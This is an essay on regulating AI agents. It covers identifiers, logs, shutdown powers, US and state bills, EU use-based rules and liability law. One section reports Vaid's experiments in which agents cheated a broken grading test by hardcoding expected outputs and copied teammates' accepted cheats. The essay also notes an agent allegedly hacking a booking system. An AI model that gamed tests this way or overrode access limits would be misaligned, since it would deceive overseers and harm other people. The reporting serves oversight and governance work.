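Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and colleagues argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that if agency is the source of the danger, the safest level may be none. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations but take no actions to please people or pursue aims. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of confident assertions. On Boddy and Joseph's scale, it would have no goals to persist in and would take no independent action.

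Such a system could still be very useful. Chai and Railton mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a program that people don't usually consider an agent because it only makes predictions. But their argument that systems learn by acting suggests that a Scientist AI might fall behind agents in fields where progress depends on trying things out. People could run the experiments for it, but the work would go only as fast as they could run them.

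Somebody could easily turn a non-agentic model into an agent by putting it in a loop with tools, like any other model, and carrying out whichever actions it rated most likely to achieve a goal. A rule requiring non-agentic models would therefore also have to control scaffolds and tools, much as the previous section's rules do.

Boddy and Joseph describe their approach as a step towards reducing the same risks while keeping some of the benefits of limited agency. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies will probably go on building agents, and suggest that a Scientist AI could help guard against them. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the scaffold would block the action if the estimate was too high. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, for instance, an agent might be free to book a hotel but not to change the settings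 of a power station. The guard would have to estimate the probability of rare events accurately, and testers would need to check its estimates against what happened. But the guard would assess each action when the agent tried to take it, so it would not matter whether the agent recognised a test.

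## Identity, traceability and interaction between agents as targets

Suppose a small hotel receives 300 bookings in one night, all made by AI agents with stolen card details. The manager would want to know how many people were behind the bookings, which company ran the agents, and whether anyone could stop them before the next night. The manager couldn't learn any of this by testing the agents' model, because thousands of other customers may use the same model to make honest bookings.

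Even the companies involved may not know the answers. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and that customers may not know those weaknesses. An agent can also delegate work to other agents, so a user may not know which software carried out a task. A 2026 review for the UK's financial regulator, which Reed and colleagues quote, warns that regulators may be unable to identify anyone responsible for an AI system's decisions.

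*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to find out who is using agents and for what: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It presents these as options and calls for more research before governments require them.

### Agent identifiers

An identifier shows that an agent took part in a transaction. The deployer is usually best placed to issue it, because everything the agent sends passes through the deployer's computers. When an agent books a room, for example, the deployer can add an identifier to the request that goes to the hotel's website. Pictures need a different kind of identifier, such as a watermark, which a determined user can often remove.

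Someone has to decide which outputs carry an identifier, who can see it and how specific it is. With a general label, the hotel would know only that an agent had made the booking. That would satisfy a law requiring machines to disclose that they aren't human, but the hotel still couldn't tell whether the 300 bookings had a common source. A unique identifier for each running agent could link a booking to a user, a deployer and a developer.

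Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" with further information, which could include the underlying model and its test results, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. The hotel might learn only that a known deployer ran the agent, while an investigator with a good reason could obtain the customer's name.

The hotel also has to check that the identifier is genuine, since anyone can copy a line of text. The deployer could sign each request with a secret key, and the hotel's software could check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves who issued the identifier, but not that the card is accurate or that the agent is still following its user's instructions. An agent taken over by a prompt injection would still send requests with valid signatures.

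After an incident, investigators can use the identifier to find out whom to ask. In an example from Chan and colleagues, victims report an agent that runs financial scams, the regulator matches the identifier on the transactions to a card, and the deployer investigates the agent or shuts it down. This works only if the deployer cooperates or the regulator can compel it to.

### Logs and monitoring

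To investigate, the deployer needs a log of what the agent received and did. The hotel can keep its own log of the requests it received. The deployer's log is better for working out why the bookings happened, and the hotel's provides a check if the deployer's is incomplete. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, which human agents don't do. But current agents are opaque, and they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

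Real-time monitoring can work without stored logs, just as a messaging service can delete abusive messages without keeping everyone's conversations. It is most useful for clear rules, such as a spending cap, because the monitor has to recognise a violation immediately. Logs are needed for harm that is discovered later. Chan and colleagues therefore think some logs may have to be kept after the agents they describe no longer exist, and that investigators may need to combine the logs of several agents if one continues another's work.

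Many business customers want logs kept briefly or not at all. Some deployers offer services that keep no logs, and Chan and colleagues mention a Google service that kept them for 72 hours. If the hotel discovered the fraud only when banks reversed the payments weeks later, a 72-hour log would already have been deleted.

Agents that create other agents can also make activity harder to trace. If an agent starts five sub-agents and each of those starts five more, a single request involves 31 agents. Failing to record the link to one of the first five would hide that sub-agent and the five it started. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A deployer can record the sub-agents its own scaffold starts, but may not notice if an agent opens an account with another company and runs a sub-agent there.

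### A registry and a duty of loyalty

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill would give consumers a right to use an agent of their choice on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. These platforms would have to provide an interface for the agents on fair terms, and the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

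The Senate draft that Warner released in June would allow the FTC to let a provider register by attesting to its own compliance. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the wording appears to let the agent start work in the meantime. A certificate would create a presumption of compliance that evidence could rebut. The FTC could remove providers that broke the rules, and platforms could refuse access to agents from unregistered providers.

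CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that providers would have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator. The draft bill is less explicit. It would require the FTC to ensure that platforms can verify requests made on a user's behalf, and a federal standards agency to find ways of verifying an agent's identity. A platform might therefore learn that an account holder had authorised an agent without learning that person's name.

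Users could withdraw an agent's authority at any time, and the FTC would have to create a way to notify platforms promptly. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express permission, and the second agent would have the same duties as the first. In principle, this would close the gap in traceability that sub-agents create.

Mark Warner's office describes the agents' main obligation as a "duty of loyalty". The draft forbids an agent to benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Users can't waive these protections by accepting terms of service. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so even a small bias in a popular agent could lead to a large fine.

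Agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions, except for records that the user had told them to delete. The exception protects honest users' privacy, but it would also let the person behind the hotel fraud delete the evidence. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. The bill also doesn't settle who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake.

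### Does the technology exist?

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) objects that the June draft requires technology that doesn't exist. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, says the missing technology includes reliable records of what an agent did and why, a switch for withdrawing consent, and better security and privacy controls than anyone now has. When several agents interact, it may also be impossible to trace a bad result to the one responsible. Goodman doesn't consider this fatal to the bill, because government can push industry to develop the technology.

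The objection is strongest for records of why an agent acted, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. But the draft requires only records of actions, which ordinary software can keep. Existing tools can also partly handle withdrawal of consent. A platform can cancel an agent's access key, just as it can log out a stolen phone. It can't make the agent forget what it has read, undo a purchase, or cancel the agent's keys for other websites.

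Loyalty is harder to check. Shoppers care about price, quality, status and ethics but often don't state their priorities, so an agent has to guess. Goodman notes that if the agent picks a more expensive hotel, it may be difficult to tell an honest mistake from favouritism.

A regulator could learn more from many purchases than from one. It could give an agent 1,000 pairs of equally good hotel offers, in which one hotel in each pair pays the agent's provider a commission, and vary which offer comes first. A loyal agent should choose the commission-paying hotel about 500 times. If the agent chose it 560 times, no single booking would look suspicious, but a loyal agent would produce a result at least that lopsided less than one time in a thousand. The test would catch only conflicts of interest that the regulator thought of, and an agent might recognise that it was being tested. The regulator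 could repeat the comparison with real purchases, though the offers would be less evenly matched.

### Finding agents on a network

The Stop Rogue AI Act is a bill about agents inside an organisation's computer network, whether an employee started them or they arrived as part of another company's software. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 9 September (Josh Gottheimer's office, 2026, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*). It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them in real time, and withdrawing their access.

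*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) adds that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would cover tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Sabin also reports that other AI bills had made little progress in Congress this session.

IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) quotes Gottheimer's claim that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". A number plate would be a better comparison, because a driving licence shows that somebody has passed a test, while these standards are mainly about finding an agent and its owner. Number plates are also compulsory.

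The inventory is the most useful part of the bill, because a company can't withdraw access from an agent it doesn't know about. It is also the hardest part to get right, because an agent that works through an employee's browser and account can produce activity that looks like the employee's own. NIST would have to work out how to tell the agent's activity from the employee's. A company that missed such agents could still produce an inventory that looked complete. An auditor could check by secretly starting a few harmless agents on the network and counting how many the company found.

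### Shutting agents down

A platform can cut off one agent, a deployer can suspend a customer with hundreds of agents, and a developer can switch off a model that it runs for everyone. Each successive step stops more harm but interrupts more honest work. Good identifiers let officials choose the narrowest step that will work. If the hotel can trace the 300 bookings to one customer, the deployer can suspend that customer without interrupting its other customers.

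Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers all of these steps except the platform's. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models the department considers too dangerous. Companies would need the technical ability to suspend accounts, cut off users' access and shut a system down completely. According to Ted Lieu's office, the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

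These thresholds spare small companies, even those whose agents are causing serious trouble. Downloaded copies of open-weight models would also be out of reach. Chan and colleagues warn that the shutdown may do damage if hospitals or banks depend on the agents. A law could require regular drills in which the company stops a group of agents and their sub-agents and measures how long the last one takes to stop. Customers who depend on the agents would also need to practise working without them.

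### Cheating that spreads

Identifiers and logs help less when agents learn bad behaviour from one another, because the behaviour may already have spread by the time the first offender is removed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The behaviour studied was reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

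Each agent received a programming problem with a test whose expected answer was wrong, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to change the test or write code specific to its inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. A cheating agent typically wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

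Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. From the second round, each agent could open a shared file of its teammates' submitted code, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

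This comparison may exaggerate the effect. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on, so agents working on them would be more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. Other experiments avoid this by using planted files and the same problems in each condition. In those experiments, adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. The 44 per cent rate is probably so high because one sentence told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, that sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat.

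Rejecting the cheats was only a partial remedy. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the system had already accepted it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Cheating rose to 30 per cent in three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Cheating persisted more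 in another experiment, where agents solved both problems in one conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't.

These rates don't apply to agents in general, because every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

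Even so, a regulator that tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have seen a rate of 7 per cent and would have had no warning of what happened in teams. It could instead require deployers to test agents in the groups they will work in, plant one violation, and count how many agents follow it. Deployers also control the shared files and decide when the system labels work as accepted. Vaid recommends that they accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then.

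### Correlated behaviour in finance

Agents can also cause harm together without seeing one another's work. Suppose 100 investment firms each use an agent that has a 1 per cent chance each day of wrongly selling everything it holds. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more agents sell on the same day is about one in 13 million. If all 100 run on the same model and make the same error in response to the same news, they all sell on 1 per cent of days, or two or three times in a trading year. Testing any single agent would show the same 1 per cent error rate in both cases.

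Chan and colleagues warn that agents built on a common model may share weaknesses, and that agents can react to one another in destabilising loops. Their example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. According to a report US regulators published later that year, a program was selling a large number of futures contracts at a rate tied to trading volume. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. These were conventional programs, and each could follow its own rules correctly while together they drove prices down.

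A financial regulator could ask firms which model each trading agent uses and add up how much money depends on each one. It could also watch for many agents trading in the same direction. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar check for price-fixing, in which correlated price movements trigger an alert. The alert would only be a reason to investigate, since competing airlines' agents may all raise fares when fuel becomes more expensive. Warner's planned bill on AI and financial stability addresses a different problem. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Warner's office, 2026) describes it as dealing with AI-generated content that could disrupt markets.

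Requiring firms to use different models may not prevent similar mistakes, because models from different developers may have learned from much the same data. The requirement could also push some firms towards worse models. A pause in trading is more dependable. In 2010 an automatic five-second halt in the futures market helped to stop the fall in prices, and the exchange didn't need to know who was running any of the programs.

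### People who refuse identifiers

A criminal can run an open-weight model on a private computer and leave out the identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help find large groups of such agents, because these groups use a lot of computing power. A few dozen agents on someone's own hardware would escape notice.

Websites could turn away agents without identifiers, but an agent that operates a browser can pass as a person. To keep it out, a website would have to ask every visitor to prove that they are human. That might be reasonable for opening a bank account, but not for reading the news. Identifiers are therefore most useful when an honest operator's agent malfunctions, and for businesses that can insist on them, such as banks. For other websites, limits on what any visitor can do are a better defence. A hotel, for example, could take a deposit from every customer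 before it holds a room.

### Privacy and small developers

As people delegate more tasks to agents, records of what agents do reveal more about the people using them. A government that wanted to watch its critics could use logs of their travel, shopping and messages, and Chan and colleagues point out that a deployer can monitor agents more easily than anyone can monitor people. They recommend collecting more information only where the risk is higher, and giving investigators the minimum they need, which would often be totals or records without names.

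Registration also takes a larger share of a small developer's income than of a large one's. Warner's office argues that the AI AGENT Act would help start-ups because platforms would have to admit start-ups' agents on equal terms. That would benefit a company with products to sell. But the June draft also treats as providers people who run an agent only for themselves. A student who wrote a program to look for cheap textbooks through a platform's new interface would have to register with the FTC and take reasonable measures to ensure that the program met every duty in the bill, including the duty of loyalty to its user, who in this case is the student.

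The simplest correction is to exempt people who run a few agents for themselves. Financial regulation has a similar threshold. The US futures regulator collects identifying information about traders above a certain size, partly so that it can add up one trader's activity across several accounts and brokers. An exemption for agents would likewise require someone to count all the agents each person runs. Otherwise, the person behind the hotel fraud could claim to be 300 people with one agent each. A certification body could do the counting instead of the hotel or the government. It could check each person's identity once, count that person's agents, and give websites only a signed confirmation that the number was below the limit.

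## Rules based on use, developer or outcome

After a user in Australia asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another customer's place, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Lawmakers could regulate the agent's autonomy, hacking ability, permissions or tendency to work around a refusal. But breaking into a computer system is already a crime, and the customer who lost the place has the same complaint however autonomous the agent was. Some lawmakers and regulators therefore base their rules on what people use an agent for, which company developed its model, or what harm results, rather than on the agent's properties.

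### Use: the EU's high-risk categories

Most agents count as "AI systems" under the EU's AI Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws already cover, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a listed use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

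The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider must check that it meets these requirements. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and keep the logs for at least six months.

Regulating use makes sense because the same mistake can be trivial in one use and serious in another. An agent that misreads a CV can lose somebody a job, while one that misreads a recipe wastes a little food, even if both run on the same model with the same autonomy. Use is also a fairly stable basis for rules, because a rule for recruitment agents still applies when a company changes the model its agent runs on. Officials who understand hiring can supervise those agents.

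General-purpose agents fit this scheme badly, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Suppose a software company advertises an agent for everyday office work and forbids its use in hiring. The agent is not high-risk, though it would be if the company advertised it for ranking job applicants. If a manager at a customer then uploads 40 CVs and asks the agent to pick the best five, the customer may take on the duties of a provider under Article 25, because it has changed the system's purpose. The software company may never find out, and the manager is unlikely to know that one request could make the employer responsible for technical documentation it cannot write.

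A system built for a listed use may still be exempt. Its provider can argue that it poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, or does preparatory work for an assessment that a person will make. Systems that profile people don't qualify. An agent that collects applicants' references might be exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it started comparing the applicants' work histories.

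The categories were difficult to apply even before agents became common. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under a draft of the Act. It judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent not, and could not clearly classify the other 40 per cent. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The final Act differs from the draft, and the sample doesn't represent all AI systems. General-purpose agents may be even harder to classify, because each of the 106 systems had a stated function and an agent may not.

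In June 2026 the EU also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, 16 months later than the original date, and to 2 August 2028 for products. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figures suggest, it will grow about twentyfold in 16 months.

The list's most serious problem is that it omits tasks such as booking a fitness class, buying a flight or paying a supplier's invoices, although an agent doing them can lose a great deal of money. The European Commission can add new uses within the eight areas, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation. A use-based law is therefore a good way to protect people applying for jobs or credit, whose risks lawmakers already understand, but it is much weaker against an agent that does harm while carrying out an ordinary errand.

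### Developer: California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies regardless of what their customers do. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

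Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

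New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, follows much the same plan after amendments that replaced a condition based on computing costs with California's revenue condition. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It takes effect in January 2027.

These laws still take the agent's properties into account. California defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few ways of causing such harm, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. So the company's size and training compute determine whether the law applies,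 but a company that is covered must then assess its models' autonomy and behaviour.

A developer-based law can cover agents that no customer has ever used. California requires large developers to regularly submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This coverage matters when a single company has tens of thousands of agents doing research internally. The EU's high-risk categories would seldom cover such agents, because internal AI research isn't one of the listed uses. The burden of California's law is also small, because only a handful of companies meet both of its conditions.

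Critics object that small developers of capable agents escape these laws. A start-up with a dozen staff can download an open-weight model, write a scaffold that makes it much better at hacking, and sell the result without training anything. Neither state's law would apply to it. The revenue condition creates another gap, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors could train the world's most capable model before it had sold anything. In California it would still have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but it would not need a risk framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, based on a company's spending on AI research, would cover this laboratory but not the start-up.

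How much it matters whether a law covers small developers depends on the harm. Some attacks can be carried out only by the newest models, and small companies are usually some months behind in building these, so a law that covers the leaders will at least provide a warning. California also requires officials to review its definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. Developer size has little to do with the risk of ordinary fraud or a hacked booking system, and harms such as losing one place in a fitness class fall far below California's definition of a catastrophe.

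### A federal duty of care

US senators have discussed a federal law that would also apply to developers. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the law would cover the most capable models and require companies to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The government might also be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

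A duty of care would go further than California's law, under which a large developer mainly has to publish a plan and keep to it, because officials could also decide that the plan was inadequate. But Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and few companies develop such models, so there is little common practice to compare a developer with. Stan describes a dispute over who would run the safety tests, and the outcome could determine how demanding the duty was in practice. The draft would also stop states from enforcing some of their own laws on the risks of AI models. If it overrode California's law, a standard that nobody has yet defined could replace a working disclosure rule.

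The bipartisan bill's prospects are poor. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, when President Trump suggested that existing law was sufficient, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the responsible committee, said that it could not take up the bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats then won both chambers. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they may propose their own legislation after taking control in January, so the bipartisan draft may never reach a vote.

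### Outcome: the same duties whoever acts

A third kind of law applies when somebody breaks a legal duty or causes harm, whether through an agent, an employee or older software. The UK has mostly taken this approach. Four of its regulators, which cover competition and consumer protection, financial services, data protection and communications, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) is meant to inform debate. A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*, reports the forum's position that an organisation is equally responsible for obeying the law however autonomous its agents are. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement of 30 October 2026, explains how existing law applies to personal agents, which act for individuals.

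Existing laws apply without a definition of an agent, and they cover a corner shop as well as a large AI company. But one agent can raise problems under several of them. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) repeats the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's example of a retail assistant that could concern all four of the forum's regulators at once. Such an assistant might mislead a customer about a price, disclose an address and recommend an unsuitable loan in the same conversation.

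UK businesses seem to like the approach. Wiggin, another law firm, reports that they asked regulators to regulate for outcomes rather than divide tools into "agentic" and "non-agentic". They want duties to reflect what a system does and how autonomous it is, so autonomy would still affect how strict those duties are. The forum also concedes that greater autonomy and interactions between agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility". An injured customer may therefore have no realistic way to prove that a company is responsible, even when it is responsible in law.

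Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must be able to show that it complies with the law. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that when hackers obtain personal data, the organisation that held the data must prove that its security was appropriate. Under a similar rule for AI agents, victims would not have to explain the inner workings of a system they have never seen.

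The same court had ruled a week earlier on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates people's credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. A supplier can therefore be responsible under data protection law even when another company deals with the customer.

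Courts have also rejected attempts to blame the software or the customer. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected its argument that users can check the answers themselves. Both rulings show that judges can apply old principles to new software, but each concerned a company speaking to the public through its own service. They are less helpful when several companies have contributed to what an agent did.

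California's AB 316 puts part of this principle into law. It prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and the law doesn't decide who should pay damages.

### Negligence and strict liability

Axios describes a central dispute over whether companies should be liable for any harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only if they failed to take reasonable precautions (negligence).

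The choice between negligence and strict liability can affect whether an agent is profitable, as an invented example shows. A company earns £0.20 from each booking its agent makes, but without safeguards each booking causes other people an average loss of £0.40. An automated check costs £0.10 a booking and reduces that loss to £0.15. A court would probably consider it negligent to omit the check, since it costs £0.10 and prevents £0.25 of harm. With the check, the company makes £0.10 on each booking, and other people bear the remaining £0.15 loss. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay that £0.15 as well and would lose £0.05 on each booking, so it would have to improve the agent, raise its price or stop.

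If the £0.20 is the whole benefit of a booking, stopping is the right result, because the agent does more harm than good even when the company is careful. But if a booking is worth more to customers than they pay, a company that can't raise its price might withdraw an agent that people would be better off keeping. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, considers agents generally and questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

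Negligence also raises difficult questions about an agent's properties. To decide whether a company took reasonable care, a court would need to know what the agent could access, who approved its actions and how it had behaved in tests. The court would have to answer these questions after the harm, with expert witnesses on both sides, whereas a regulator could answer them once for everybody. Under strict liability, the court would have fewer of these questions to answer, though the victim must still show what caused the loss.

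The EU is about to apply a form of strict liability to software. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats AI systems as products and makes manufacturers liable for defective ones even if they were careful. Courts can take into account a product's ability to learn after sale, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. A traveller whose agent wasted £600 on the wrong hotel would therefore need another basis for a claim, as would the customer who lost a place in the fitness class.

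The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims bring fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Incidents in which agents caused trouble during testing, before commercial release, have renewed calls for such a law. Rules about products already sold fit these cases poorly.

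Neither form of liability works well if the harm is much larger than the company. For example, a company with £20 million in assets might run an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £1 billion of damage. The expected damage is £1 million a year, but the company can lose no more than £20 million, so its expected loss is only £20,000 a year. It has little financial reason to spend £100,000 on a safeguard, even one that would remove the danger. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk and pay the claim.

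In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability can also discourage companies of any size from researching the dangers of their models. A developer that investigates a new danger creates documents that a victim's lawyer can later use to prove the danger was foreseeable. The public depends on this research because developers are best placed to discover what their models can do. Ramakrishnan concludes that society urgently needs rules that apply before harm occurs, with officials or independent experts who can check that developers are looking for risks. The argument is strongest where the law holds developers liable for dangers they knew about but not for those they failed to investigate. A legislature could weaken the incentive to avoid research by requiring developers to run certain tests, so that having no results would itself count against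 them.

### Knowledge and control in the supply chain

Reed and colleagues object more generally to holding the deployer responsible for whatever its agent does. They argue that regulation assumes the responsible people can foresee and control an activity's risks. They cite two legal scholars, Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only if the same party has the knowledge and the control at the same time. With agents, the knowledge and the control often belong to different companies.

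Suppose a start-up had used a large developer's model to build the agent that hacked the fitness company. The developer might not have known that the agent had a browser, the start-up might never have seen the developer's test results, and the user might have known about neither the browser nor the results. Each could truthfully say that, given what they knew, they could not have foreseen the incident.

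Reed and colleagues give several reasons why the firm that ultimately uses an agent may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know that it has created one. The risk may also come from combining two products that are harmless separately, and appear only when the agent is in use. Treating the agent like an employee or a machine doesn't avoid the problem, because legal responsibility for employees and machines also depends partly on what was foreseeable and what precautions people took.

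They propose that the regulated firm deploying an agent remain primarily responsible, while developers and the companies that adapt models share responsibility according to their contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Regulators would extend their powers to these suppliers and supervise more actively, since examining a firm's records afterwards does little to manage risks that arise while an agent is working.

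The objection is much stronger against negligence than against strict liability, which doesn't require the defendant to have foreseen anything. Strict liability can also push deployers to find out how an agent fails. For example, a bank that has to pay for every wrongful transfer has good reason to demand the developer's test results before it buys an agent. A small travel company that accepts a developer's standard terms online can't demand them, however large its potential liability. Liability for deployers therefore works best when they are large enough to bargain, and other deployers need a law that requires suppliers to disclose known failures.

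*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI fits traditional liability law better than people generally assume. Existing law already has ways to deal with shared responsibility. Under EU data protection law, for example, if several organisations are responsible for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, which can then claim contributions from the others. The victim doesn't have to work out who knew what, and the organisations, which have the logs and contracts, settle the shares among themselves.

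A United Nations model law on automated contracts, which Reed and colleagues mention, makes the person who uses an automated system responsible for the contracts it makes, unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. If an agent orders 40 hotel rooms instead of four, the traveller may still have to pay, but a hotel should realise that an order for 40,000 rooms is a mistake.

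Neither rule helps if nobody can reconstruct what happened. Srinivasan thinks current law assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, which does not hold when several agents interact. Srinivasan wants policymakers to require a way to trace agents' actions before courts have to improvise. Outcome-based law therefore depends on the identifiers and logs that rules about the agents themselves would require.

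### Gaps in American liability law

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts warn US law may not cover agents that act against their instructions. Weil (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, and calls for legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

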